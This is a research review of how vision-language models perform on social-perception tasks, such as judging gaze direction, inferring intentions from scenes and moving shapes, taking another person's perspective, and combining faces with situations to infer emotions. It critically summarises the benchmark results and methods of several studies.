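The team tested this explanation in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They took 1,360 new photographs of one man at a table. In the natural condition, he turned his head however he liked. In the congruent condition, he pointed his head and eyes at the same object. In the incongruent condition, he kept his head still and looked at the other objects one by one. Any change in a model's answers across such a series must be due to his eye movements or to randomness.

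The researchers tested five VLMs and two tools built to track gaze. GazeLLE is a vision network trained to mark the point a person is looking at, and Moondream2 is a small VLM with a gaze function. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the natural condition and how the team classified each model based on the other two conditions. The human scores come from the earlier photographs, which were about equally hard.

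| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 88 | 76 | Not tested |
| GazeLLE | 78 | 67 | 47 | Head only |
| Moondream2 | 78 | 58 | 41 | Mostly head |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 46 | 31 | Head only |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 41 | 30 | Mostly head |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 64 | 43 | 29 | Mostly head |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62 | 43 | 30 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59 | 39 | 28 | Head only |
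| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 | |

GPT-5.2 was right 45 per cent of the time when the man's head and eyes pointed the same way and 28 per cent when they didn't. In 58 per cent of the series in which only the eyes moved, it gave the same answer every time, compared with about 20 per cent expected by chance. A model that ignored the eyes would produce roughly these figures. With three objects on the table, such a model might pick the object the head faces 45 per cent of the time. If it split its other answers evenly between the other two objects, it would be right 27.5 per cent of the time when the eyes pointed at one of them. The match is approximate because the photographs had two to four objects.

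GPT-5.2 may use eye direction slightly, rather than relying on head direction alone. When the objects were far apart, its answers shifted a little in the direction the eyes were looking, and across all distances this effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

GPT-4o, InternLM and Moondream2 made some use of the eyes. The farther the man's eyes moved from the object his head faced, the farther the models' answers moved from it too. A model could produce this result by identifying both objects correctly and picking between them at random. Or it might estimate only roughly where the eyes point and rely on the head for the rest. A model picking at random would choose the object in front of the head equally often whether the man looked one object away or three, while a model using a rough estimate would choose it less often as the distance grew. GPT-4o chose it less often as the distance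 grew, and InternLM did so only with three objects. None of the models seemed to pick at random between two correctly identified targets.

These results also show that the effect of camera angle is not a reliable sign of whether a model uses the eyes. GPT-5.2 was the only one of the seven models that did worse from the side, as people do, yet it hardly used the eyes. GPT-4o did no worse from the side but used the eyes a little. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a side view could lower a model's accuracy for another reason, such as difficulty tracking directions in three dimensions. Varying the difficulty ruled out pure guessing, but showing which cue the models relied on required moving the eyes and the head separately.

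Infants go through a similar stage. According to *The regulatory function of social referencing in preschoolers with Down syndrome*, typically developing infants at first turn to follow another person's head, and begin to follow the eyes specifically at around 10 months.

### How much the head bias explains

The head bias can't fully explain the low scores. In the congruent condition, where head and eyes point the same way, the head alone gives the right answer, but GPT-5.2 was still wrong more than half the time. It also seems to be poor at working out which object a head is facing. A smaller version of GazeLLE shows the bias more clearly. It was correct 63 per cent of the time in the congruent condition, but only 16 per cent, well below chance, when head and eyes pointed different ways.

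The study also tested people only on the earlier photographs, so it doesn't show how much a turned head misleads them in the incongruent ones. People presumably do much better than 28 per cent. All the incongruent photographs show the same man, though the models had done about equally badly with the two actors in the earlier set.

Zhang and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Telling the models the order of the objects from left to right raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, so trouble finding the objects was not the main problem. GPT-5.2 answered with a single letter every time, which leaves little room for errors in extracting its answers. Larger pictures did not help either. On a sample of 100 photographs, it scored 39 per cent at the standard width of 448 pixels, 34 per cent at 896 pixels and 39 per cent at 1,024 pixels. People had succeeded with the 448-pixel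 pictures, so those contained enough detail for the task.

### Gaze in everyday photographs

GazeLLE and Moondream2 score about as well as people on GazeFollow, a standard collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked where each person was looking. Yet when the man at the table was looking at one of four objects, GazeLLE identified the right one only 47 per cent of the time. Everyday photographs allow shortcuts that the table scenes don't, because the head usually points the same way as the eyes and the rest of the scene often suggests what the person is looking at, such as a phone in their hand.

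*Enhancing Gaze Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models for Gaze Following* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the second shortcut. The researchers asked a VLM to mark the parts of each photograph likely to attract the person's attention, judging from the scene. They then split the GazeFollow photographs by whether the person was looking at one of these likely targets. GazeLLE's direction was off by 11 degrees on average when the person was looking at a likely target and 21 degrees when they were not. Part of this gap may arise because unlikely targets are harder for anyone to find. But in some of its worst errors, GazeLLE chose a prominent object in the opposite direction from the person's gaze, which is hard to explain unless it was relying on the scene.

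General-purpose VLMs do worse than specialised networks on GazeFollow. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) asked models for the coordinates of the point a person was looking at. On 1,000 photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 16 degrees and ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking by 22, compared with 11 for the best specialised network. Open models were off by 24 to 30 degrees. The study did not separate head direction from eye direction, so Gemini's lead over the other VLMs could come from better use of the eyes, the head or the scene. Zhang and colleagues left Gemini 3 Pro out of their incongruent test because Google limited how fast they could query it.

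*Eyes on VLM* also tested whether models could tell if two people were looking at each other, if one was looking at the other's face, and if both were attending to the same thing. It concludes that VLMs come much closer to specialised networks on these social questions. However, the measure makes the gap look smaller than it is. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would get an F1 score of 0.67. On shared attention, the open models scored between 0.63 and 0.69, Gemini 0.73 and the specialised network 0.82. The result for mutual gaze is more convincing, with ChatGPT scoring 0.88 and the specialised network 0.90, but when two people in a photograph face each other in conversation, a model can usually answer correctly without seeing their eyes.

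### Why GPT-4o can pass the eyes test and fail here

GPT-4o scored well above people on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, but did barely better than chance when asked which of four objects a man was looking at. These results are compatible because the first task requires matching a photo of someone's eyes to a word for a mental state, while the second requires working out where the eyes are pointed.

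A model can name an expression by matching the shape of the lids and brows to words that often accompany that shape. The eyes test shows only the eye region, so it can't measure whether a model can identify what the person is looking at. To do that, a model has to locate the iris between the corners of the eye, combine its position with the angle of the head, and extend the resulting line to an object. A small error at any step can lead to the wrong object. The model also can't learn a fixed association between eyes and objects, since the same pair of eyes can be looking at a kettle in one photograph and tulips in the next.

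The eyes also take up very little of the picture in the gaze test, whereas they fill the frame in the expression test. If the man's head were 75 pixels wide in a 448-pixel photograph, each eye would be about 15 pixels wide, roughly the width of one patch. His iris might move only a pixel or two when he looks from one object to the next. The small size of the eyes can't fully explain GPT-5.2's failure, since larger pictures did not help it, but it does make the task different from naming the expression in a close-up.

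A model with GPT-4o's strengths and weaknesses could therefore correctly label a woman's expression as alarmed but misidentify what alarmed her. The correct label would make the wrong explanation more believable.

### Attempts to remove the head bias with prompts

Zhang and colleagues used 16 prompts, some with instructions to focus on the eyes, or to find the face, then the eyes, and then trace the line of sight. These instructions made no significant difference to any VLM's accuracy except InternLM's, which changed by less than 1 percentage point. But every prompt also stated that the models didn't need to report intermediate reasoning, and GPT-5.2 reported none.

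Vision-language models may judge gaze direction better when they write out their reasoning. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues tested four prompts on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. With a plain prompt, its estimates of gaze direction were off by 48.5 degrees on average. Asking it to analyse the picture step by step reduced the error to 36.2 degrees, and listing specific steps, including the direction of the head and eyes, reduced it to 33.5. Adding two worked examples reduced it to 30.7. None of these changes improved answers to the social questions, and the worked examples made them worse. The improvement in direction is substantial, but the test used everyday photographs, where a model can improve a lot just by judging the head's direction more accurately. The result therefore doesn't show that written reasoning would make a model follow the eyes when the head points elsewhere.

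### Attempts to remove it with training

Training on gaze produces larger gains. In *VL4Gaze*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) turned GazeFollow into 489,000 questions and answers and trained Qwen3-VL-8B on most of them. When the model had to classify a person's gaze into one of eight directions, its average error fell from 58 degrees to 9. On a sample of 1,000 items, the trained model was off by about 8 degrees, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 29, Claude Opus 4 by 41 and GPT-5 by 45. So even a small VLM can learn to report gaze direction accurately in ordinary scenes. But because these are again everyday photographs, the model may have learned mainly to rely on head direction.

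Zhang and colleagues trained GazeLLE on a set of photographs that included their incongruent ones. Its accuracy rose from 16 to 34 per cent on new incongruent photographs and from 65 to 77 per cent in the natural condition. They take this as a proof of concept that the bias comes from training data rather than the network's design. The evidence is suggestive but thin. The training set had only about 1,600 photographs, and GazeLLE learned to answer 98 per cent of them correctly. Although the test photographs showed the same people in the same rooms, it still missed two-thirds of the incongruent ones. GazeLLE is also not a VLM, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would work on GPT-5.2 or Qwen.

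More training on gaze doesn't always help. When Wang, Huang and colleagues retrained all of GazeLLE on ordinary gaze data, its error on photographs with unlikely targets fell only from 21.1 to 20.7 degrees. They then confined most of the changes to the part of the network's processing that represents the person's head, and penalised the network for placing the target outside a cone extending from the head in the true direction of gaze. This reduced the error to 18 degrees. The method makes the network rely less on the scene, but a network could avoid the penalty on most photographs by following the direction of the head.

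Better evidence that training data matters comes from specialised programs that estimate gaze direction from a picture of the face. In *Gaze4HRI*, Sezer, Küçük and colleagues (2026) had about 50 people hold their heads in a fixed position and look at points on a table. They measured the true directions of head and gaze with motion-capture cameras. The error of one program, MCGaze, grew by 0.99 degrees for every degree between head and gaze, almost the same as the one degree expected from a program that outputs only the direction of the head.

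The team also tested two versions of another program, GazeTR. They trained one on Gaze360, a collection of videos of people in everyday settings, and its error grew by 0.38 degrees per degree of conflict. GazeTR's developers had trained the other, publicly released version on ETH-XGaze, a set of laboratory photographs with a very wide range of combinations of head and eye direction, and its error did not grow significantly. Both versions have the same network design, so the difference must come from the training. But a third program, PureGaze, was hardly affected by the conflict with either dataset. Its training method discourages the network from relying on a person's appearance or the lighting, which suggests that the way a network learns can also protect it from the head bias.

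## Attributing intentions from movement and action

VLMs do well at inferring people's intentions from pictures of everyday scenes. In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 37 models on IntentBench, which has 100 questions about the intentions behind what people in pictures are doing. Many of the pictures show ambiguous everyday social situations. Every model scored above the chance level of about 25 per cent, and GPT-4o came close to the score of a group of college students.

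On PerspectBench, a companion set of 241 questions about how a scene looks from another position, none of these models beat the 29 per cent expected from guessing. The test adapts a task by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, in which a child looks at a model of three mountains and picks the photograph that matches what a person in another position sees. Gao and colleagues used three or four cans instead of mountains and a doll instead of a person. Larger models did better on the intention questions but not on the viewpoint questions, and a model's score on one set did not predict its score on the other.

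Gao and colleagues think people can understand others either by applying general knowledge, for instance that someone running towards a bus probably wants to catch it, or by building an internal model of the other person's situation and reasoning from it. Viewpoint questions seem to need an internal model, which the team suspects VLMs don't have.

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) included questions about both intentions and viewpoints in a larger benchmark. People scored 82 per cent on intentions and 92 on viewpoints. GPT-4o scored 85 and 43, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 88 and 55. But seven of the 30 models in the main results table did better on viewpoints, scoring 24 to 35 per cent on intentions and 55 to 83 on viewpoints. Most of the seven are reasoning models, yet the text of the paper reports that reasoning models did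 worse on viewpoints than comparable ordinary models, so the columns for those seven may have been mixed up. The contrast between intentions and viewpoints is better supported for models like GPT-4o, on which both studies agree.

### Whether a familiar scene gives the answer away

If a photograph shows a man running beside a bus with his arm raised, a model could answer that he wants to catch the bus without registering his movement, because captions of such pictures usually mention catching the bus. Gao and colleagues raise this worry themselves, since pictures like those in IntentBench are probably common in training data, while pictures of dolls looking at cans are rare. They also consider whether the models failed to recognise the cans, but reject this because the scores on PerspectBench were below chance, which suggests that the models consistently chose the camera's view. That is a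 good reason to doubt that recognition was the problem, but it doesn't show that the models used people's actions to infer their intentions on IntentBench.

The benchmark in *Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?* uses several kinds of question about each real-world image, so the pictures don't differ between kinds of question. Across 61 models and more than 2,200 questions, the results followed the order in which these abilities are thought to build on one another in people, except for questions about how things look from another viewpoint. The models' weakness on viewpoint questions therefore doesn't depend on unusual pictures, though a familiar scene could still make the questions about intention easy.

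Two other findings suggest that models sometimes answer from familiar patterns rather than from the details of a picture. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, asked four models open-ended questions about 30 images. The smaller models sometimes named the right intention while misreading the visual cues they relied on. The models also often struggled with complex situations such as bullying and cheating, where the obvious reading of a scene may be wrong. Li and colleagues altered 45 of their pictures so that the same question had the opposite answer. GPT-4o and some other models did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, which would be expected if they answered from the familiar pattern. However, those 45 pairs cover many abilities besides understanding intentions.

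### Triangles that coax and mock

A stricter test replaces the scene with moving geometric shapes. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a film of such shapes, and most viewers described them as characters with social goals. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (August 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on a later set of these films, the Frith-Happé animations.

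Each of the 12 clips shows two triangles moving silently for about 20 seconds. In the four "theory of mind" clips, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other. In the four "goal-directed" clips, one chases or follows the other. In the four "random" clips, the triangles drift independently. The models had to describe what was happening in their own words, and the prompt contained no mental-state words.

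Each description received two scores. Intentionality (0 to 5) measures how far the description attributes deliberate action and mental states to the triangles. Appropriateness (0 to 3) measures how well it fits the story behind the clip. "The triangles move up and down" would score low on intentionality, and "the large triangle coaxes the small one out of the box" would score high. But if the clip was meant to show mocking, the second description would score lower on appropriateness.

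On the theory-of-mind clips, the nine models averaged 2.31 for intentionality and 0.94 for appropriateness. Zhang and colleagues compared this with the averages of two groups in a 2002 study, typical adults (4.3 and 1.7) and autistic adults without intellectual disability (2.9 and 0.5). Treating the two scores as coordinates on a graph gives the distance to the typical adults as

√((4.3 − 2.31)² + (1.7 − 0.94)²) = √(3.96 + 0.58) = 2.13

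and the distance to the autistic adults as

√((2.9 − 2.31)² + (0.5 − 0.94)²) = √(0.35 + 0.19) = 0.73

The models' average is therefore about 2.9 times closer to the autistic average, slightly less than the "more than three times" in the paper's abstract. Each of the nine models was also closer to the autistic average.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the human averages are only reference points and that the comparison is not a diagnosis of any model. It also isn't good evidence that the models resemble autistic adults. The models scored lower than the autistic adults on intentionality but higher on appropriateness. Any set of very poor descriptions would count as "closer to autistic adults". For example, a blank page, scoring 0 on both measures, would be 2.9 from the autistic average and 4.6 from the typical one.

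The comparison between types of clip is more informative.

| Clips | Models' intentionality | Models' appropriateness | Distance to typical adults | Distance to autistic adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 2.31 | 0.94 | 2.13 | 0.73 |
| Goal-directed | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random | 0.92 | 2.57 | 0.88 | 1.08 |

On average, the models described chasing and drifting much as typical adults do. They fell well short only on the theory-of-mind clips, in which one triangle tries to influence the other's mind, and they attributed hardly more intention to those than to a chase. Individual models differed widely on the theory-of-mind clips. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 3.08 and 1.42, while Grok 4.3 scored 1.00 and 0.17.

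### Sixteen stills and three machine judges

The people in the 2002 study watched animations, while the models got a single image of 16 stills from each clip in a four-by-four grid, which is less than one still per second. Coaxing and mocking depend on timing, such as a pause before one triangle approaches again, and much of that timing is lost between stills.

Zhang and colleagues chose the grid after testing several formats with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts video. The scores for its descriptions of the grid and of the full video were about 86 per cent similar. That is reassuring, but the result comes from one model and three clips, only one of which was a theory-of-mind clip. When the stills were numbered from 1 to 16, five of the nine models gave the three types of clip the expected order of intentionality, with theory of mind first and random last, whereas none did without the numbers.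 However, numbering barely raised the average for the theory-of-mind clips.

In two further checks on four of the models, the researchers reversed the order of the stills or showed only one still from the middle of the clip. Reversal had almost no effect on the theory-of-mind scores. With one still, the intentionality score for the theory-of-mind clips fell from 2.65 to 1.96, about three-quarters of its original value, even though the models could see no movement. The score for the random clips rose from 0.98 to 1.48. A single frame evidently prompts these models to describe some intention, perhaps because two triangles near an enclosure resemble other pictures of this kind.

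Zhang and colleagues conclude from these checks that the low scores are not caused by how they presented the clips. But both checks remove or scramble information about movement, so they can't show how the models would perform with more of it. The checks are better evidence that the models make little use of the order of events, like the VLMs that named emotions equally well from shuffled video. Testing people on the same grids would show how much of the shortfall comes from the format.

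Three small language models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba judged the descriptions, using the rules that human raters had used in the original research. Before the main test, they gave the expected scores to 14 example descriptions, but these came from published papers and may have been in the judges' training data. Excluding each judge's scores for models from its own family did not change the median intentionality score for any type of clip. But nobody compared the judges' scores with human ratings of the nine models' descriptions, so a systematic difference could have gone unnoticed.

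A model asked only to describe an animation may report the movements literally, even if it would pick "coaxing" from a list. Psychologists have a multiple-choice version of the triangles test, which would help distinguish a literal style of description from a failure to infer the intention.

### Goals in animated video

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, avoided several of these problems. They generated animations in which two trapezoids move around a walled area, push circles, and help or obstruct each other. The software gave each trapezoid a goal, such as moving the blue circle to the yellow corner. That goal produced the movement, so it is a more certain correct answer than most tests of emotion have.

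People watched 100 of these clips and chose each shape's goal from a list of 36 options. They chose correctly 78 per cent of the time. When they judged whether the shapes' relationship was friendly, neutral or hostile, they were right 89 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only VLM tested, received the clips as video and did worse than people. It had more trouble with goals than with relationships, and it did poorly when two shapes competed for the same object. In such a tug of war, both shapes hold on to one circle and move with it, which can look like cooperation.

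Ying and colleagues compared Gemini with a program called SIMPLE, which works out goals by simulation. The program starts from a hypothesis about what each shape wants, how it regards the other and how strong it is. It simulates how the shapes would then move, compares the result with what happened, and revises the hypothesis. The likelihood of the observed movement s under a hypothesis h is proportional to

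P(s | h) ∝ e^(−β Σ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖)

where the sum adds up the distance between the observed state sₜ and the simulated state ŝₜ at every moment. Ying and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the simulation for one hypothesis is off by a total of 20 units, the expression equals e^(−1), or 0.37. If another is off by 60, it equals e^(−3), or 0.05. The hypothesis with the smaller error becomes about seven times as likely as the other, provided they were equally likely to begin with.

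SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's choices at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while Gemini's correlations were below 0.6. SIMPLE had an advantage because it receives the exact positions of the shapes instead of pixels and runs the same kind of simulation that generated the clips. Gemini also had to list exactly ten goals for each shape, with a probability for each. The sample answer in the prompt gave goals probabilities of only 0.11 to 0.15, which may have led Gemini to spread its probabilities too evenly. That would lower its correlation with people more than its accuracy, which depended only on its top choice.

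Even so, Gemini fell short here without still images or machine judges, so these are less likely to fully explain the triangle scores. But results from one 2025 model can't show how well newer models infer intentions from movement.

### Saying what someone sees and acting on it

Attributing mental states is useful mainly because it can guide action. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the Director Task, which the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000. The same nine models saw computer-generated pictures of a table with three coloured blocks. A figure called the director stands on the far side, and a partition hides one block from the director but not from the model.

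Suppose the partition hides the largest block from the director, who says, "Move the largest block to the right." The director can see only the small and medium blocks, so the instruction must refer to the medium one. A model that picks the hidden block has relied on its own view, a mistake psychologists call an egocentric error.

For each of 12 scenes, the researchers asked the model in separate prompts which blocks the director could see and which block to move. A third prompt combined the two questions, so the model had to work out the director's view before choosing a block. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 12.

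| Model | What the director sees | Which block to move | What the director sees (joint prompt) | Which block to move (joint prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
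| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All models | 71% | 12% | 64% | 59% |

The models could usually identify what the director saw, but they rarely used that information to choose a block. Gemini 3.0 Pro made 12 of the 13 correct choices. The other eight models made only one between them, a success rate of about 1 per cent. On 78 per cent of all trials, the models moved the block the director couldn't see.

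The joint prompt helped most of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0 to 10. These three models had the information and could use it, but did so only when the prompt led them to. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the clearest remaining gap between describing the director's view and acting on it. It described the view correctly in eight scenes but chose the right block in only two. GPT-5.4 also failed to choose correctly, but under the joint prompt it usually got the director's view wrong as well.

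Simple difficulties with the pictures or the instructions don't explain the errors. Zhang and colleagues retested seven of the models with the partition removed, or with the director on the model's side of the table. The largest or smallest block in view was then the right answer, and every model chose it in at least 11 of the 12 scenes. Adding a fourth block to the original task made little difference to the error rate, so the number of blocks probably wasn't the obstacle either.

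The models answered the plain question without first writing out any reasoning, which limits what the result shows about ordinary use. Many current systems reason before they answer, and that might lead some to consider what the director can see. The plain prompt also didn't specify whether the director's view mattered, so a model could have taken "the largest block" literally.

People make egocentric errors too. In one version of the task, adults reached for the wrong object 24 per cent of the time, and children with an average age of six did so 52 per cent. To compare models with people, Zhang and colleagues subtract accuracy at choosing a block from accuracy at saying what the director sees. The average gap was 59 percentage points for models, about 44 for adults, and 59 to 72 for groups of children and adolescents.

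This measure can mislead. Kimi K2.6 has a gap of 42 points, close to the 44 of typical adults, because it was poor at saying what the director saw and never chose the right block. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes, so its gap is 0, which is nearer to the 34 points of autistic adults than to the 44 of typical adults. The paper's main conclusion is that for eight of the nine models, the nearest adult group differs between the Director Task and the triangles. Because the gap can mislead when a model always or never chooses the right block, the counts of right and wrong choices are better evidence than those matches.

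### Knowing that a view differs and working out how

The Director Task tests only whether a model can tell if someone can see a block. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell how something looks from the other side. They photographed a toy monkey behind an upright card with characters such as "81" printed on the front, and asked models what the monkey sees. The expected answer is the string rotated 180 degrees, "18".

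In a comparison, 24 models recognised in 90 per cent of their answers that a monkey's view of a string of characters differs from the camera's, but they correctly identified what the monkey sees in only 10 per cent. When the models had to rotate the characters with no monkey involved, they were right 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In the full test of 103 models, about three-quarters of all answers gave the string as the camera sees it.

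Wang and colleagues argue that the models have the separate abilities but can't combine them. The models' near-chance performance on rotation already explains much of the failure, though some models did worse than their separate scores would predict. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, always recognised that the views differed and rotated characters correctly half the time, but got the monkey's view right only 34 per cent of the time.

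A more basic problem is that the answer key fits a card lying flat between two people, but the card in the test is upright. A viewer behind it would see its blank back, or mirror writing if the ink shows through. For example, the key gives "p" for "d", but a "d" seen from behind would look like a "b". The test shows that models often repeat the camera's view, but its low scores are weak evidence about whether they can work out what another viewer sees.

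### Helping or misleading another agent

Acting in the Director Task means naming a block, whereas *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, August 2026) uses a game in which the action has to influence someone else. Two agents share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One agent knows which one and must either help the other find it or mislead the other. Over ten rounds, both agents move, turn and show facial expressions, and they talk in every third round. At the end, the game opens whichever box the uninformed agent came closest to.

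The prompts also varied the informed agent's level of reasoning. At the lower level, the agent acts on its own preferences without considering how the other agent will interpret its behaviour. At the higher level, it represents what the other agent believes and tries to change that belief. In the competitive game, a lower-level agent should walk straight to the reward and reveal its location, while a higher-level agent should lure its rival to the empty box.

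Yan and colleagues tested 11 open VLMs on 200 games each. Telling the models to reason at one level or the other did not reliably change their behaviour in the expected direction. Most models did not move and look consistently towards either box when they played the informed agent. InternVL3.5-14B gave clear signals in the cooperative games, but the uninformed agent's final choice was almost unrelated to them. Models can therefore fail either to express what they know or to use what another agent expresses.

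The images contributed little. Replacing them with blank ones hardly changed MiniCPM-V 4.5's behaviour and improved the direction of InternVL3.5-8B's signals in cooperative games. Both models also received a text description of the agents' preferences and positions, so they could play without using the images.

One system, the researchers' own PCM-LLM, passed all the conditions. It combines a language model with a hand-built component that tracks beliefs and links them to actions. Its success shows that the game can be won, but it isn't directly comparable with the other systems because that component was designed for this kind of reasoning. Training two InternVL models to imitate its individual moves made them worse at cooperating but improved their results in some competitive games.

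The study covers only one kind of game and has no human players for comparison. Its largest VLM has 14 billion parameters, and three of the 11 models mostly failed to steer their agent towards either box, so some failures may reflect trouble with controlling a body through text. The scores also measure only behaviour, and the prompts supplied much of the information about the other agent, so the study doesn't establish that a model had a correct belief but failed to act on it. The Director Task is better evidence of a gap between belief and action, because it measures both a model's answers about what another viewer can see and how the model uses that information in the same scene.

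## Combining a face with knowledge of the situation

People often know what has just happened to someone before they see the person's face. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2019), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, give the example of a man who has lost his job but is smiling. His smile conflicts with the unhappiness one would expect from the job loss. A VLM has to reconcile the same kinds of evidence when a user uploads a photograph of someone and explains in the prompt what happened to them.

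To judge whether a model does this well, researchers need a standard for how much each cue should count. One standard is the ideal observer, a hypothetical reasoner who draws the conclusion the evidence supports under stated assumptions.

### The rule for an ideal observer

Ong and colleagues start from a simple causal model, in which a situation causes an emotion and the emotion causes an expression. Let e stand for the emotion, s for the situation and f for the face. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the emotion given both cues is

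P(e | s, f) ∝ P(s, f | e) P(e)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(e) is the prior, the probability of the emotion before the observer knows the situation or sees the face.

The next step needs an assumption of independence: for a given emotion, the situation has no further influence on the face. P(s, f | e) then splits into P(s | e) P(f | e). Bayes' rule also shows that P(s | e) is proportional to P(e | s) / P(e), and P(f | e) to P(e | f) / P(e). Substituting both gives

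P(e | s, f) ∝ P(e | s) P(e | f) / P(e)

The observer therefore multiplies the two separate estimates and divides by the prior, which would otherwise count twice because each estimate already includes it.

Suppose a woman has just won a prize, which on its own makes it 90 per cent likely that she is happy and 10 per cent likely that she is sad. Her face on its own looks 80 per cent likely to be sad and 20 per cent likely to be happy. If both emotions have a prior of 50 per cent, the rule gives

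happy: 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.36

sad: 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.16

Dividing 0.36 by the total of 0.52 makes her about 69 per cent likely to be happy. The situation outweighs the face because it favours happiness by 9 to 1, while the face favours sadness by only 4 to 1. If her face looked 95 per cent likely to be sad, the probability of happiness would drop to 32 per cent. If her face were completely ambiguous, at 50 per cent for each emotion, the probability would stay at 90 per cent. The rule gives neither cue a fixed priority, and an uninformative cue has no influence.

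The prior can also change the answer. If the woman is happy 70 per cent of the time, the same two estimates make her only 49 per cent likely to be happy now. Her face is stronger evidence in this case because it lowers the probability of happiness from 70 per cent to 20, rather than from 50 to 20, and the prize is weaker evidence.

The independence assumption often fails in ordinary life. A waiter may smile at a rude customer because his job requires it, so the situation affects his face directly, whatever he feels. An observer who applied the rule would count the smile as evidence of happiness. As Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, the rule assumes that an expression means the same thing in every context, which critics of basic emotion theory dispute.

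### How closely people follow the rule

Ong and colleagues tested the rule on people by showing them the result of a character's gamble along with the character's face or a remark. The rule accurately predicted which emotions people attributed to the character. But a gamble is an unusually simple situation, since an observer can learn most of what they need to know from the sum won.

Goel and colleagues used 604 photographs of professional actors, each paired with the scenario that the actor was portraying. Separate groups rated 13 emotions from the face alone, the scenario alone or both. Predictions from the scenario alone correlated best with the ratings based on both, at 0.865, compared with 0.840 for the rule and 0.660 for the face alone. The rule beat the scenario alone only for amusement and happiness.

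The difference between 0.840 and 0.865 is small, and the rule and the scenario did about equally well when people rated how certain they were of each emotion instead of how intense it was. The actors also tried to express what the scenario called for, so their faces may have added little to a detailed description. The result shows that people can judge many emotions without the face, but it is weaker evidence about how they judge them when a face contradicts the situation.

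People may also combine cues by simply averaging them. In *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* (2025), Ortega, Murai and Whitney had 944 people rate characters in film frames and videos. Some saw only the character's face and body, some only the background and some the whole picture. The researchers compared a plain average of the two cues with a Bayesian model, which gives more weight to the less ambiguous cue. For groups of people watching videos, the average correlated at 0.906 with ratings of the whole picture, and the Bayesian model at 0.886. When they predicted each person's ratings from that person's own judgements of the separate cues, the Bayesian model did slightly better overall, at 0.596 against 0.589, though the average fitted some individuals better.

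In the example of the prizewinner, a plain average of the two estimates gives 55 per cent happy instead of 69. A model that followed the rule perfectly could therefore get a lower score because its answers differ from those of people who don't follow it.

### Stories with outcomes, appraisals and faces

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models reason about emotions and situations as people do. Its test stories draw on appraisal theory, which holds that a person's emotion depends on how they evaluate an event given their goals and expectations. In one story, Amy applies to a local state college and a private liberal arts college. Whether a rejection from the state college disappoints her depends on which college she wanted to attend.

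The researchers had a language model write 20 background stories, each with two possible outcomes and two appraisals. Each appraisal had two versions, so there were eight versions of each story. In Amy's story, the appraisals were which college she wanted and whether she thought she could influence the decision. Ten stories used these two kinds of appraisal. In the other ten, the appraisals were whether the outcome was safe and whether the character expected it.

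For each version, the test-taker had to infer the emotion, the outcome or one of the two appraisals from the other three. This gave 32 questions per story. The team then added a computer-generated face to each question to make a second set of 32, for a total of 1,280 questions across all the stories. To create the faces, they used theory to assign each version an emotion, such as "frustrated" for someone who misses a goal they thought they could control, and built the face from the muscle movements associated with that emotion.

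The researchers collected about 20 answers per question from 567 people. On the stories about safety and expectation, people chose the emotion assigned by theory 41 per cent of the time, but they agreed with the majority of the other participants 69 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore treated the majority answer as correct, and compared how often GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it with how often individual people agreed with the majority of the others. The table gives some of the results for questions without faces. Chance is 25 per cent for emotions and 50 per cent for everything else.

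| What had to be inferred | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (goal and control stories) | 64.0 | 62.3 (Claude) |
| Outcome (goal and control stories) | 91.7 | 80.9 (GPT-4) |
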